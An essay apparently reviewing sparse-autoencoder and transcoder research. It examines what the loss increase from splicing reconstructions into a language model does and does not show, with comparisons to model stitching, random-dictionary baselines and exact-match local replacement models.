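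With this baseline, most of the gap in KL between the random splices and the SAE went away, and at layer 6 the two values were nearly equal. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) say in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that the effect disappeared. Lee and Heimersheim themselves are more careful, because the match varied considerably between layers and they couldn't explain why.

Their result accounts for the gap that Gurnee found, but it doesn't change how much the SAE increases the loss. At layer 6, the SAE's errors seem to do about as much harm as a random mixture of features of the same length. This suggests that training has not confined the unavoidable errors to places where they do little harm, as one might hope it would.

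### Splitting the error in two

Engels and colleagues looked at the error vector itself, which they call dark matter. They used SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and fitted a matrix $B$ that predicts the error from the activation as well as a linear map can. This splits the error into two parts:

$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(x - \hat{x} - Bx)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$

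On held-out activations, the linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE. Shrinkage alone can't explain this linear error, because it would make the error proportional to $x$, and the predicted error had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the activation.

To measure how much damage each part of the error does, they added one part at a time back to the reconstruction and spliced in the result. Splicing in $\hat{x} + Bx$ leaves only the nonlinear error, so the fall in loss shows how much the linear error had raised it. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they compared the fall in loss with each part's share of the norm and of the variance. Both parts mattered roughly in proportion to their size, though the linear part may have done slightly more damage than its size predicted.

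So size can be a decent guide to harm, at least when comparing the more and less predictable parts of the error. This doesn't contradict Gurnee's result, because both parts come from the failure to rebuild real activations, and neither is spread evenly over all directions like his random vectors. How predictable an error is also need not be related to how sensitive the later layers are to it.

The linear and nonlinear parts of the error seem to differ in other ways. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its entries were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. The researchers also found that in middle layers, the nonlinear error stays about the same size as SAEs get larger if the number of active entries is fixed. If that trend continues, larger SAEs won't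 eliminate the nonlinear error or bring the loss increase to zero.

### Training on the damage itself

If distance is the wrong target, an SAE can train on the damage instead. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, put the SAE's output into the running model during training and minimised

$D_{\text{KL}} + \phi \|f\|_1$

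where $f$ is the sparse code and $\phi$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The target model's weights stay frozen. This end-to-end SAE gets no reward for matching the original activation, so it can make large errors in directions that don't affect the output.

In GPT-2 small, the loss increase from an end-to-end SAE was less than 45% of that from a standard SAE with the same number of active entries. At layer 6, a standard SAE needed about 69 active entries per token to keep the loss increase to roughly 0.145 nats, while an end-to-end SAE needed about 28.

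Braun and colleagues worried that the end-to-end SAE might get the right output through different computations from those the original model uses. For example, it could learn a direction that exploits a transformation in a later layer that the original model uses for another purpose, or not at all. Some evidence supported this worry. After the splice, the activations in every later layer were much further from the originals than with a standard SAE, even though the output probabilities were similar. SAEs trained from different random starting points also learned quite different features, which suggests that many sets of directions can produce the same outputs.

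They therefore tried a version with an extra penalty on the squared error in the later layers:

$\dfrac{\beta}{L - l} \sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \|\hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\|^2$

Here $l$ is the layer with the splice, $L$ is the number of layers, and $a^{(k)}$ and $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ are the activations at layer $k$ without and with the splice. This version kept most of the improvement in loss. Its errors in the later layers were close to a standard SAE's, and its features were stable across starting points. It makes the model less likely to reach its output by a different route, but approximately matching activations don't prove that the computation between them is the same.

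Braun and colleagues discuss whether optimising for the measure spoils it. They answer that an explanation that accounts for more of the model's performance is better, so one should optimise for that directly. This is a good argument for using end-to-end SAEs, but the splice is still a weak check on them because they are trained to do well on it. Lee and Heimersheim found that the errors of end-to-end SAEs stay nearly harmless up to a length of about 50 and then become damaging very quickly. They also expected end-to-end features to affect the model's output more strongly than standard ones, but found that they didn't.

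Much of the improvement takes little training. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on squared error and added KL only for the last 25 million tokens, a few percent of a typical training run. This cut the loss increase by 20–50%. A rank-2 change to the SAE achieved more than half of that gain. Combining several repair methods added little, so Karvonen suspects that they all correct the same simple error. If so, part of the loss increase from a standard SAE has little to do with missing concepts.

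It's less clear that the repaired SAEs are better explanations. On SAEBench, Karvonen's finetuning improved some scores, such as how well single entries pick out known concepts, and worsened others, such as the removal of spurious correlations. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) reports a similar disconnect. Across six SAEs at one site in Gemma-3 1B, reconstruction error had almost no correlation with how well the effects of individual features predicted their combined effect on behaviour.

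In an extreme case, *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an SAE whose splice lowered the loss below that of the original model. Its squared error was nearly twice that of an SAE that keeps the $k$ largest entries, and its KL was more than four times as high. The paper attributes the lower loss to the SAE discarding parts of the activation that don't help with the prediction, which moves probability towards the correct token. On this account, the higher KL reflects sharper predictions rather than a corrupted reconstruction. But a model that predicts better than the original still behaves differently from it, so the lower loss is not evidence of behavioural faithfulness.

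### Adapting the model to the SAE

Chen and colleagues adapted the model instead of the SAE. They added a low-rank correction to each weight matrix $W$, so that $Wx$ became $Wx + ABx$, where $A$ and $B$ are small trainable matrices. They trained these matrices to minimise the KL divergence between the original model and the adapted model with the SAE in place. On SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, 15 million tokens of training closed 30–55% of the loss gap, leaving loss increases of 0.01 to 0.17 nats.

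After adaptation, the splice tests whether slightly retrained layers can work with the reconstruction. In these experiments, only layers after the splice were adapted, so they could only use information that survived in the reconstructions. The improvement therefore suggests that some of the original damage came from information that survived in a form the later layers couldn't use well. Adapting only the next layer gave 88% of the improvement from adapting all later layers, which fits this account. But the adapted layers may also have learned to guess better from what was left, so the improvement doesn't measure exactly how much information the SAE kept.

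Chen and colleagues checked whether the adapted model computed its outputs in a different way, as Braun and colleagues had feared for end-to-end SAEs. Activations after the splice moved slightly closer to those of the original model, which is mildly reassuring. The average loss also improved, but the loss got worse on 37% of tokens. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability researchers usually want to understand a fixed model, and that changing it may be unacceptable for some purposes.

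### Several layers at once

Errors build up quickly when researchers splice at several layers at once. The first SAE passes its error to the layers above. The second SAE, which was trained on clean activations, receives an unfamiliar input and adds its own error. When Chen and colleagues inserted five SAEs into Llama 3.1 8B, the loss rose to almost 10 nats, worse than predicting every token from its overall frequency. The loss was 7.83 nats with seven SAEs at a different set of layers, so the choice of layers matters as well as their number. Adapting the model reduced the seven-SAE loss to 2.78 nats. Replacing all of a model's MLPs with transcoders also passes errors from layer to layer.

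Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, changed what each SAE has to learn. Much of an activation in the residual stream is information carried forward from earlier layers, so SAEs trained separately learn the same things again and again. For each pair of neighbouring layers in a chosen set, they fitted a map $h_{m+1} \approx A_m h_m + c_m$ and trained the later SAE only on what the map couldn't predict. To rebuild an activation, they applied the map to the previous reconstruction and added the SAE's output:

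$\hat{h}_{m+1} = A_m \hat{h}_m + c_m + \hat{r}_{m+1}$

where $\hat{r}_{m+1}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of the unpredicted part.

These residualized SAEs, or ReSAEs, reconstructed activations less accurately than ordinary SAEs. In Pythia-1.4B, their FVE rose from 0.780 to 0.864 as the number of active entries increased, compared with 0.823 to 0.902 for ordinary SAEs. But in Gemma 2 9B, replacing four to seven layers raised the loss by 0.74 to 1.09 nats with ReSAEs and 1.59 to 2.37 nats with ordinary SAEs. Poduval and colleagues point out that FVE measures variance "in a coordinate system the model itself does not privilege", and conclude that ReSAEs keep more of what the next layers use.

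Those figures come from a sequential test, in which each SAE receives activations already altered by the earlier splices. Poduval and colleagues also ran a "teacher-forced" test, in which each SAE encodes the activation from an unmodified run. In that test, the ReSAEs' loss increase in Gemma fell to between 0.026 and 0.058 nats. Most of the damage in the sequential test therefore comes from errors carried forward from earlier splices, and a teacher-forced score alone would badly understate that damage.

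For ordinary SAEs in Pythia, splicing layers jointly did far less damage than the sum of the damage from splicing each layer separately, especially with few active entries. One likely reason is that further errors do less additional damage when a model already predicts badly. With 80 or more active entries, the joint damage from ReSAEs was closer to the sum, so single-layer tests were a better guide to their combined effect.

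In the sequential test on Pythia, ordinary SAEs had lower loss than ReSAEs when few entries were active, and ReSAEs did better only at 160 and 320 active entries per layer. Ordinary SAEs were also usually better for removing spurious correlations. Where ReSAEs did better, some of the improvement may come from using a larger code. The layers after the last splice depend only on the last reconstruction, which an ordinary SAE builds from one layer's code and a ReSAE builds from the codes of all the chosen layers.

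### Better reconstruction, worse output

With ReSAEs, worse reconstruction went with better predictions across two kinds of explainer. *Counterexamples to Local Reconstruction Gain as a Proxy for Final Fidelity* (Hoshi, Miyashita and Deguchi, 2026) reports cases within a single model where bringing one layer's output closer to the original made the final predictions worse. The paper studies approximated attention, not SAEs. To save computation on long texts, some systems let attention read only a few selected tokens, then add an estimate of what the omitted tokens would have contributed.

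Hoshi and colleagues tried 36 combinations of layer, task and estimation method. In 26, the estimate clearly brought the attention output closer to that of full attention, but in five of those, it moved the final probabilities further from the full model's. Two of the five increases remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the larger of the two, at layer 15 of Qwen3-0.6B, the estimate typically removed about 38% of the squared error but increased the final KL by about 4.6%.

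When they restored exact attention at the same layer, the final KL fell by about 4.7%, so removing the whole error helped even though removing part of it did harm. The formula for KL allows this. Suppose an error has entries 3 and 0 in two directions with sensitivities 0.01 and 1, and a correction changes the entries to 1 and 1. The squared error falls from 9 to 2, but the predicted KL rises from 0.045 to about 0.5 nats. The experiment didn't identify where in the later layers the harm arose, so it is unknown whether this happened in Qwen.

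Hoshi and colleagues had chosen in advance to measure the median improvement within each prompt, and by that measure both cases held up on a second set of 50 prompts. For layer 15, however, some other ways of averaging the local error no longer showed a clear improvement on those prompts. The reversals were also rare and small, and most local improvements didn't clearly make the output worse.

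## What a small loss increase shows and what it leaves open

Written out in full, the argument from a small loss increase to a faithful explanation runs like this:

1. When researchers splice in the reconstructions, the loss barely rises.
2. So the reconstructions keep the information that the later layers use.
3. So the explainer's code contains that information.
4. So the explanation is faithful.

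"Faithful" here means descriptively faithful, or true of the activation, and not mechanistically faithful.

The safest inference is from the reconstruction to the code. The decoder receives only the code, so any detail of a particular passage that the reconstruction reliably preserves must have come through the code. But the decoder also adds what it has learned about typical activations, and a decoder that has learned more can add more. For example, if an SAE's bias is close to the average activation, even an empty code would score about as well as mean ablation.

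A small loss increase shows only that the reconstructions were good enough for the later layers to predict about as well as before, on average, on the text and at the splice site tested. Other inferences from it are weaker.

### Rare behaviour and the average

Suppose a model has a special response to a secret phrase that affects one token in 100,000, and an explainer misses this behaviour completely. Suppose also that the loss at those tokens rises by 10 nats, so the probability of the right token falls by a factor of about 22,000, for example from 0.9 to 0.00004. This adds only 0.0001 nats to the average loss. If the splice raises the average loss by 0.1 nats in total, the missed behaviour accounts for a thousandth of the increase.

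The test would probably not detect such a small effect. A sample of a million tokens contains about ten cases of the behaviour. If the per-token change in loss has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the standard error of the average is about 0.0005 nats, five times the size of the effect.

KL divergence is never negative, so its average limits how often large values can occur. If the average KL is $m$, the share of positions with a KL of $k$ or more can't exceed $m/k$. An average of 0.01 nats therefore allows at most one position in 1,000 to have a KL of 10 nats or more. The behaviour in the example occurs at one hundredth of that rate, so ruling it out would require an average KL below 0.0001 nats.

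Researchers can also run the splice on text that contains the secret phrase, where the 10-nat loss increase would be obvious. But they must already know about the phrase, and one reason to want an explainer is to find behaviour nobody knows about.

There is some evidence that SAEs miss rare features first. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time. The most common directions were active in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about three per million. Four types of SAE trained on these activations each explained about 71% of the variance. The type that keeps the $k$ largest entries recovered 43% of the directions, while the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

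This experiment doesn't use a language model, so it measures variance rather than loss. The directions also switch on independently of each other, unlike concepts in real text. But the likely reason for the result applies to real SAEs too. A rare direction contributes little to the average squared error, so training puts little pressure on an SAE to represent it.

### Self-repair

If a reconstruction lacks something, the rest of the model may make up for it. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model was removed, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might encourage this compensation.

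*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a case in GPT-2 small, where the task is to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, known as name movers, normally contribute heavily to producing "Mary". The gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names is originally 2.57, and removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. The small change therefore understates how much the three heads normally contribute.

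Self-repair also occurs outside such tasks. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) studied single attention heads on the full range of pretraining text and found self-repair in many later layers of several models, although it was imperfect and noisy.

Some apparent self-repair occurs because certain MLP neurons erase what earlier components have written. Suppose a head adds 3 to the right token's score and these neurons respond by subtracting 1. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that apparent self-repair comes from opposition of this kind, which is already present in the intact model. Like actual repair, this opposition makes the loss increase understate the contribution that was removed.

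If a splice replaces only one MLP's output, backup components may recover the missing information from elsewhere in the residual stream. If it replaces the residual stream itself, later layers may still infer a missing fact from something correlated with it. The loss then stays low even though the reconstruction has lost information the original model used.

Self-repair can also distort loss recovered. It reduces the damage from both ablation and the splice, so it could push the score in either direction.

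These experiments removed heads and layers instead of replacing activations with reconstructions, so they don't show how much repair follows a splice. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measures how much each component matters before and after the main heads are removed, and identifies the components that become more important as backups. Researchers could try to measure repair after a splice by making the same comparison before and after it.

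### Joining halves of two networks

An older technique called model stitching relies on a similar inference. Researchers run an input through the first layers of one trained network, the sender, and pass the result to the last layers of another, the receiver. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, kept both halves frozen and trained only a simple connecting layer $s$ between them. They measured the cost as

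$\text{penalty} = \min_s L(A_{>\ell} \circ s \circ B_{\leq \ell}) - L(A)$

where $B_{\leq \ell}$ is the first $\ell$ layers of the sender, $A_{>\ell}$ is the remaining layers of the receiver, and $L$ is the loss or error rate.

Bansal and colleagues found that image classifiers trained from different random starting points could be joined with at most about 3% extra error. The error rose much more when the network supplying the activations was untrained, so the connecting layer alone could not explain the small increase. They took these results as evidence that good networks learn similar representations.

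Later experiments cast doubt on this. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined 16 small image classifiers in every combination and found that a late layer of the sending network could feed a much earlier layer of the receiving network with high accuracy. They suspected the connecting layer produced unrealistic activations that happened to give the right answer, but their numerical check was inconclusive.

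*Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) gives the clearest counterexample. The receiver had been trained to recognise greyscale handwritten digits, and the sender to recognise ten colours in images that contained no digits. After the connecting layer was trained on the colour images, the joined network classified the colours with 100% accuracy, compared with the digit network's 99.0% on digits. Replacing the sender with ten clusters of random noise also worked. The receiver's last layers needed only ten distinguishable inputs, one for each label, and the connecting layer learned to supply them.

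Much depends on how one trains the connecting layer. Task loss matching trains it to make the joined network give the right answers:

$\min_T \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(g_{>j}(T(f_{\leq i}(x))),\, y\big)\big]$

Direct matching trains it to reproduce the activation that the receiver would have had for the same input:

$\min_T \; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|T(f_{\leq i}(x)) - g_{\leq j}(x)\big\|$

Here $f$ is the sender, $g$ is the receiver, $T$ is the connecting layer and $y$ is the correct label. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compared the two on ResNets and vision transformers, two kinds of image classifier. They checked how often the best-performing stitch was the one between matching layers:

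| Training method | Same ResNet | Same transformer | Two ResNets | Two transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |

Within a single network, the matching layer is the same layer, so any matching accuracy below 100% is a serious failure. Balogh and Jelasity traced the failure to activations unlike any that the receiver normally gets. The joined network still classified images well, even though a detector could often tell these activations from real ones almost perfectly. Direct matching avoided this problem, but it barely beat chance (about 8%) between two separately trained transformers.

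Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, think task loss matching may be too loose and direct matching too strict, since direct matching also penalises differences that don't affect the later layers. As another check, they adjust an image of random noise until the sender's activation nearly matches its activation for a real photograph. If the receiver relies on different cues, it will respond differently to the two images, and a connecting layer trained on its responses to the artificial images will do badly on real ones. This check revealed differences between networks that ordinary stitching had missed.

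One could adapt the idea to explainers by finding two activations with nearly the same code and checking whether the target model responds to them the same way. If it doesn't, the code has left out information that affects the model's response.

### Where a splice differs from a stitch

These results don't transfer directly to splices. In an ordinary splice, the activation and the later layers come from the same model, so there is no mismatch like the one between colours and digits. The task also stays the same, whereas Smith and colleagues trained and tested the connecting layer on a task the receiver had never learned.

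Predicting text is also much harder to do well with little information than choosing one of ten labels. A label carries at most 3.3 bits, so the joined network can score perfectly even if very little passes through the connecting layer. A spliced language model has to assign probabilities to tens of thousands of possible tokens at each position.

The training method also matters. An SAE trained on squared error resembles direct matching. It gets no signal from the model's output, so it can't learn to give the later layers an input that merely produces the right answer. End-to-end SAEs are closer to task loss matching, and the stitching results give good reason to take seriously Braun and colleagues' worry that such SAEs reach the right output by a different route. Their remedy is to penalize errors in the later layers. Athanasiadis and colleagues developed a similar objective for stitching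 that matches activations at the connecting layer and the layers after it.

In an experiment somewhere between a stitch and a splice, Kim, Mun and Han (2026, *One Adapter Pair per Model*) trained small networks to translate activations from several language models into a shared space and back out. The training compared activations and didn't use the next-token loss. They could then take Llama's activation at the last token of a passage, translate it for Falcon, and continue the computation in Falcon's upper layers.

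On 1,000 passages, Falcon's loss was 0.008 nats lower with Llama's translated activation than with its own, but Falcon's top token changed on about 12% of passages. When Kim and colleagues sent Falcon's own activation through the shared space and back, the loss fell by 0.002 nats and the top token changed on only 2.5% of passages. Judged by loss alone, Llama's translated activation was a slightly better substitute than Falcon's own reconstructed one.

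This isn't necessarily a flaw in the translation, because both models had processed the same passage and may well have represented much of the same information about it. But it shows that an activation can preserve the loss without containing the information specific to the target model.

### Codes that nobody can read

Even if the code contains everything that the later layers use, it may explain nothing. An identity map, which copies the activation into the code and back out, has a loss increase of zero and an FVE of 1. The same is true if the encoder scrambles the activation with an invertible matrix $Q$ and the decoder unscrambles it:

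$\hat{x} = Q^{-1}(Qx) = x$

The code $Qx$ is no easier to read than $x$ was.

The shared space that Kim and colleagues built comes close to an identity map, which nobody would offer as an explanation. It has 3,072 dimensions, at least as many as the activations of each of the four models used to build it. Mapping each model's activations into the space and back gave an FVE between 0.982 and 0.989 and lowered the loss slightly, by 0.002 to 0.010 nats. The code is dense, and its dimensions have no labels. Kim and colleagues designed the space for sharing tools between models, not as an explanation, and near-perfect reconstruction is useful for that purpose.

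For a fifth model, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, the FVE was only 0.734, but the loss rose by just 0.043 nats. All these figures come from replacing the activation at one position. The later layers could still use the model's original activations at earlier positions, so splicing at every position might raise the loss more.

Kim and colleagues also trained an SAE on the shared space, with 32 of its 32,768 entries active at a time. Replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction raised the loss by 0.19 to 0.40 nats across the five models, compared with 4.5 to 8.7 nats for zeroing the activation. Choosing between the two codes by loss would favor the original shared-space code over the SAE's, even though nobody can read the shared-space code.

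We can't learn much about an explainer from a loss increase unless we also know how the code and the decoder are limited. An SAE usefully limits both, because only a few entries of the code can be active and the decoder can only add up their directions. Without a limit on the decoder, a single number with enough digits could store an entire activation. An NLA's reconstructor is itself a language model, so it is much less restricted than an SAE's decoder.

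These limits rule out the identity map, but they don't guarantee that the entries mean anything. The choice of which 160 of the 73,728 entries are active can carry about 1,600 bits, and the strengths of the active entries can carry more. That could be enough to describe an activation quite well with directions that have no meaning of their own.

### Random dictionaries and untrained models

Korznikov and colleagues tested this by training SAEs with parts fixed at random values. They trained the SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, using codes of 73,728 entries and 500 million tokens of text. In one version, the decoder's directions were fixed, so only the encoder and biases could learn. In another, the encoder's directions were fixed. A looser version let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

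With about 160 active entries, one SAE design gave these results:

| Version | FVE | Concept probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Concept probing measures how well a single entry of the code predicts a concept such as the sentiment of a text, where guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing the code can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing the others.

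When Korznikov and colleagues spliced in the reconstructions, SAEs with a fully random encoder or decoder had modestly worse cross-entropy and KL than fully trained SAEs. The version with a loosely constrained decoder roughly matched, and sometimes beat, fully trained SAEs of the older ReLU design. Its entries also seemed nearly as interpretable, scoring 0.88 compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE.

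The loosely constrained version is a weaker control than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a perpendicular component of length 0.6, and training determines that component's direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, the FVE dropped to 0.691.

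The fully random decoder is therefore the better comparison, and it reconstructs much worse than a trained one. Across three model layers and two SAE designs, the fully trained SAE had a significantly higher FVE in all 30 comparisons with the constrained versions. It did significantly better on probing in 21 of them and on editing in 20. Training clearly helps, but a respectable score doesn't by itself show that the directions are meaningful.

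Results from another field suggest that the size of the gap depends on the data. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied SAEs to two sets of vectors that describe places on Earth. On one set, with 16 active entries, training the directions reduced the unexplained variance from 47% to 8.4%. On the other, 16 entries chosen separately for each input from 1,024 random directions explained 78% of the variance, while the best 16 fixed directions explained 70%, so choosing directions for each input more than made up for their being random.

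The artificial activations also show that an SAE can reconstruct well without finding the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues ran a version in which all 3,200 directions were equally common, so rarity couldn't explain a failure to find them. Three of the four SAE types still explained about 67% of the variance while recovering almost none of the directions, and one of these found only three. The fourth type, which keeps the $k$ largest entries, found 99.9%, but this advantage didn't carry over to real activations, where its partly random versions again did nearly as well as the trained one.

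A different control trains the SAE as usual but randomises the language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the reconstruction and interpretability scores were similar to those for the trained models. Some of the structure that SAEs find may therefore come from the text or the architecture rather than from anything the model has learned. One clear difference was that SAE entries in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens in the trained models, while those in the random models mostly responded to only one or a few.

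The splice test doesn't work for this comparison. Heap and colleagues point out that a random model predicts text very badly whether it receives the original activations or the reconstructions, so the splice has no useful prediction to damage. The loss increase could be close to zero for any explainer.

Changing features one at a time may separate learned directions from random ones more clearly. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) used an SAE with 131,072 random directions as a baseline. Intervening on those directions changed the model's output in ways that made no sense to an interpreter, even in late layers. The causal editing test is easier for a random dictionary because the test trains a mask that can select many entries together.

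### What a large loss increase rules out

The splice test is much better at refuting an explainer than at confirming one. Suppose someone claims that an SAE's code contains everything the later layers use, and that its decoder turns the code back into a form they can work with. If the splice raises the loss by a full nat, the claim is false. The cases above don't weaken this conclusion, because rare behaviour, self-repair and unreadable codes only explain how a bad explainer can get a good score.

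Balogh and Jelasity make the same point about stitching. They reject task loss matching as a measure of similarity, but still consider it suitable for showing that two representations are not functionally similar. Smith and colleagues caution that a failed stitch may only mean that training didn't find a good enough connecting layer.

A splice can similarly fail because the decoder returns the right information in a form that the later layers can't use, as Chen and colleagues' adapted models suggest may happen. So a large loss increase is evidence against the code and decoder together. To test whether the code itself is the problem, one can train a better decoder for the same code and repeat the splice. A large increase also refutes only the claim that the explanation is complete, and the explanation could still be true.

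Passing a splice test is weaker evidence than failing one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose half of all candidate explainers are accurate and complete, and 95% of these pass the test, along with 60% of the others. An explainer that passes then has a 61% chance of being accurate and complete, up from 50%, while one that fails has an 11% chance.

Random baselines can help reduce the 60%. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the three constrained versions alongside any new SAE, with the same data and settings, and reporting the gap on each measure. If requiring a clear gap cut the 60% to 20% and accurate explainers still passed as often, an explainer that passed would have an 83% chance of being accurate and complete.

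## Parts the replacement model shares with the original

Random dictionaries show how much of a score comes from training the explainer. Some of the score also comes from the target model, because most of that model still runs during a splice. If the shared parts can make the right prediction with little information from the reconstruction, the loss increase will be small whatever the explanation contains.

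### Ways around the splice

How much of the original model remains in use depends on where the splice is made. A splice into the residual stream at every position blocks all routes at that depth, but the original earlier layers have already run. If they have computed "Canberra" by layer 20, an explainer at layer 20 only has to preserve that result. A good score suggests that the code contains the answer, but doesn't show how the model computed it.

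When a reconstruction replaces one MLP's output, everything that earlier parts of the model wrote into the residual stream still passes the MLP unchanged. Even with every MLP replaced, the token's starting vector and all the attention outputs still reach the end of the model. In a transformer like GPT-2, the MLPs hold about two thirds of each layer's weights, so replacing them all leaves about a third of each layer's weights original.

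If researchers splice at only one position, as Kim and colleagues did, the model can also use the original activations at other tokens to recover information that the reconstruction has lost. For example, it can use a name ten tokens back to produce an answer that is missing from the reconstruction.

The attention pattern is how much weight attention gives to each earlier token. Normalization divides each residual stream vector by a measure of its size before attention or an MLP reads it. After an ordinary splice, the model recomputes the attention patterns and normalization divisors from the altered activations, using its original weights. Some replacement models instead copy both from a run of the original model on the same text, so they share these computed values as well as the original's weights.

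### Replacing every MLP

*Circuit Tracing* uses both kinds of replacement model, one after the other. Both use the cross-layer transcoders that the researchers, at Anthropic, trained on their 18-layer model. At each layer $\ell$, the transcoder reads the residual stream $x^\ell$ and computes a sparse code, whose entries are called features:

$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell)$

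JumpReLU sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero. The substitute for the MLP's output adds up contributions from the features of this layer and all earlier ones:

$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$

In the first version, these substitutes replace all the MLPs, while attention and normalization run as usual on the substitutes' outputs. Errors therefore build up from layer to layer, as they do when researchers splice in several SAEs.

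The largest version had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Its top prediction matched the original's on 50% of the tokens tested. The researchers tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to leave out the "boring" ones. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens. The filter also removed every token the original got wrong, so the test can't show whether the replacement model makes the same mistakes.

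This figure depends on the quality of the transcoders, since nothing corrects their errors. But it also includes whatever the original attention layers and token embeddings can achieve without the transcoders.

### The version that matches exactly

A replacement model that gives a different answer can't explain why the original gave the one it did. The researchers therefore build a second version, the local replacement model, separately for each prompt:

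1. Run the target model on the prompt and store every MLP's input and output, every attention pattern and every normalization divisor.
2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoders.
3. At each layer and position, add a fixed vector, the error term, equal to the MLP's stored output minus the transcoder's output on the stored inputs.
4. Use the stored attention patterns and divisors instead of computing new ones.

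If $x^*$ is the stored input to an MLP and $T$ is a transcoder for that layer alone, the substitute is

$\tilde{m}(x) = T(x) + \underbrace{\text{MLP}(x^*) - T(x^*)}_{\text{error term}}$

On the original prompt, $x = x^*$, so the two transcoder terms cancel and leave $\text{MLP}(x^*)$. The first layer therefore produces its stored output, which gives the second layer its stored input, and so on through the last layer. Every activation and output probability matches the original model's, apart from rounding. The same argument works for cross-layer transcoders.

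The cancellation works for any $T$. An untrained transcoder, or one that always outputs zeros, would match the original equally well, because the error term would make up the difference. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) builds local replacement models for FLUX.1, which generates images by removing noise in several steps. When it traces connections between features, it returns the MLP's stored output instead of running the transcoders forward again, since the result is the same.

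Mazur and colleagues also tested the match on 512 prompts by using the local model for one denoising step at a time. The average cosine similarity between its final result and the original's was 0.985 when the local model was used for the first step and 1.000 when it was used for the last. They attribute the shortfall to rounding errors, which later steps can amplify. This kind of test can detect bugs in the code but not a bad transcoder.

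The transcoder's quality starts to matter when the input changes. Suppose an MLP writes 5 in one direction on the original prompt and the transcoder writes 3, so the error term is 2. Someone then edits an earlier activation, and the MLP would now write 9 while the transcoder writes 4. The local model still adds the original error of 2, so it gives 6 instead of 9. *Circuit Tracing* compares the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but may diverge from it elsewhere.

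With the attention patterns and divisors fixed, a feature's input, before its threshold, is exactly the sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms. The researchers can therefore draw an attribution graph in which each connection has a definite strength. Fixing attention also lets them study what information moves between tokens before asking why the model attends where it does. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, which applies the method to Qwen-3 models, states that the strengths are exact given the fixed patterns and divisors, and that they leave out any effect a feature has on those.

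The error terms also appear in the graph as their own nodes. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that cross-layer transcoders only approximate the MLPs, so the traced circuit may cover only part of the mechanism. The error terms restore the right output without explaining the missing part. Including them is a reasonable way to build a graph, and is misleading only if someone cites the exact match as evidence that the transcoders are faithful.

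### What the fixed parts contribute

The error terms make the replacement model's output match the original's automatically, so it is more useful to measure how much of the output depends on them. *Circuit Tracing* does this with a replacement score, the share of influence on the output that traces back through the graph to input tokens rather than error terms. A more lenient completeness score gives partial credit for each important node whose inputs are mostly features or tokens.

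For one prompt whose next word was "telephone", the graph from cross-layer transcoders had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80, compared with 0.37 and 0.78 for per-layer transcoders. Both local models match the original exactly, but in the per-layer model, 63% of the influence on the output starts at error terms.

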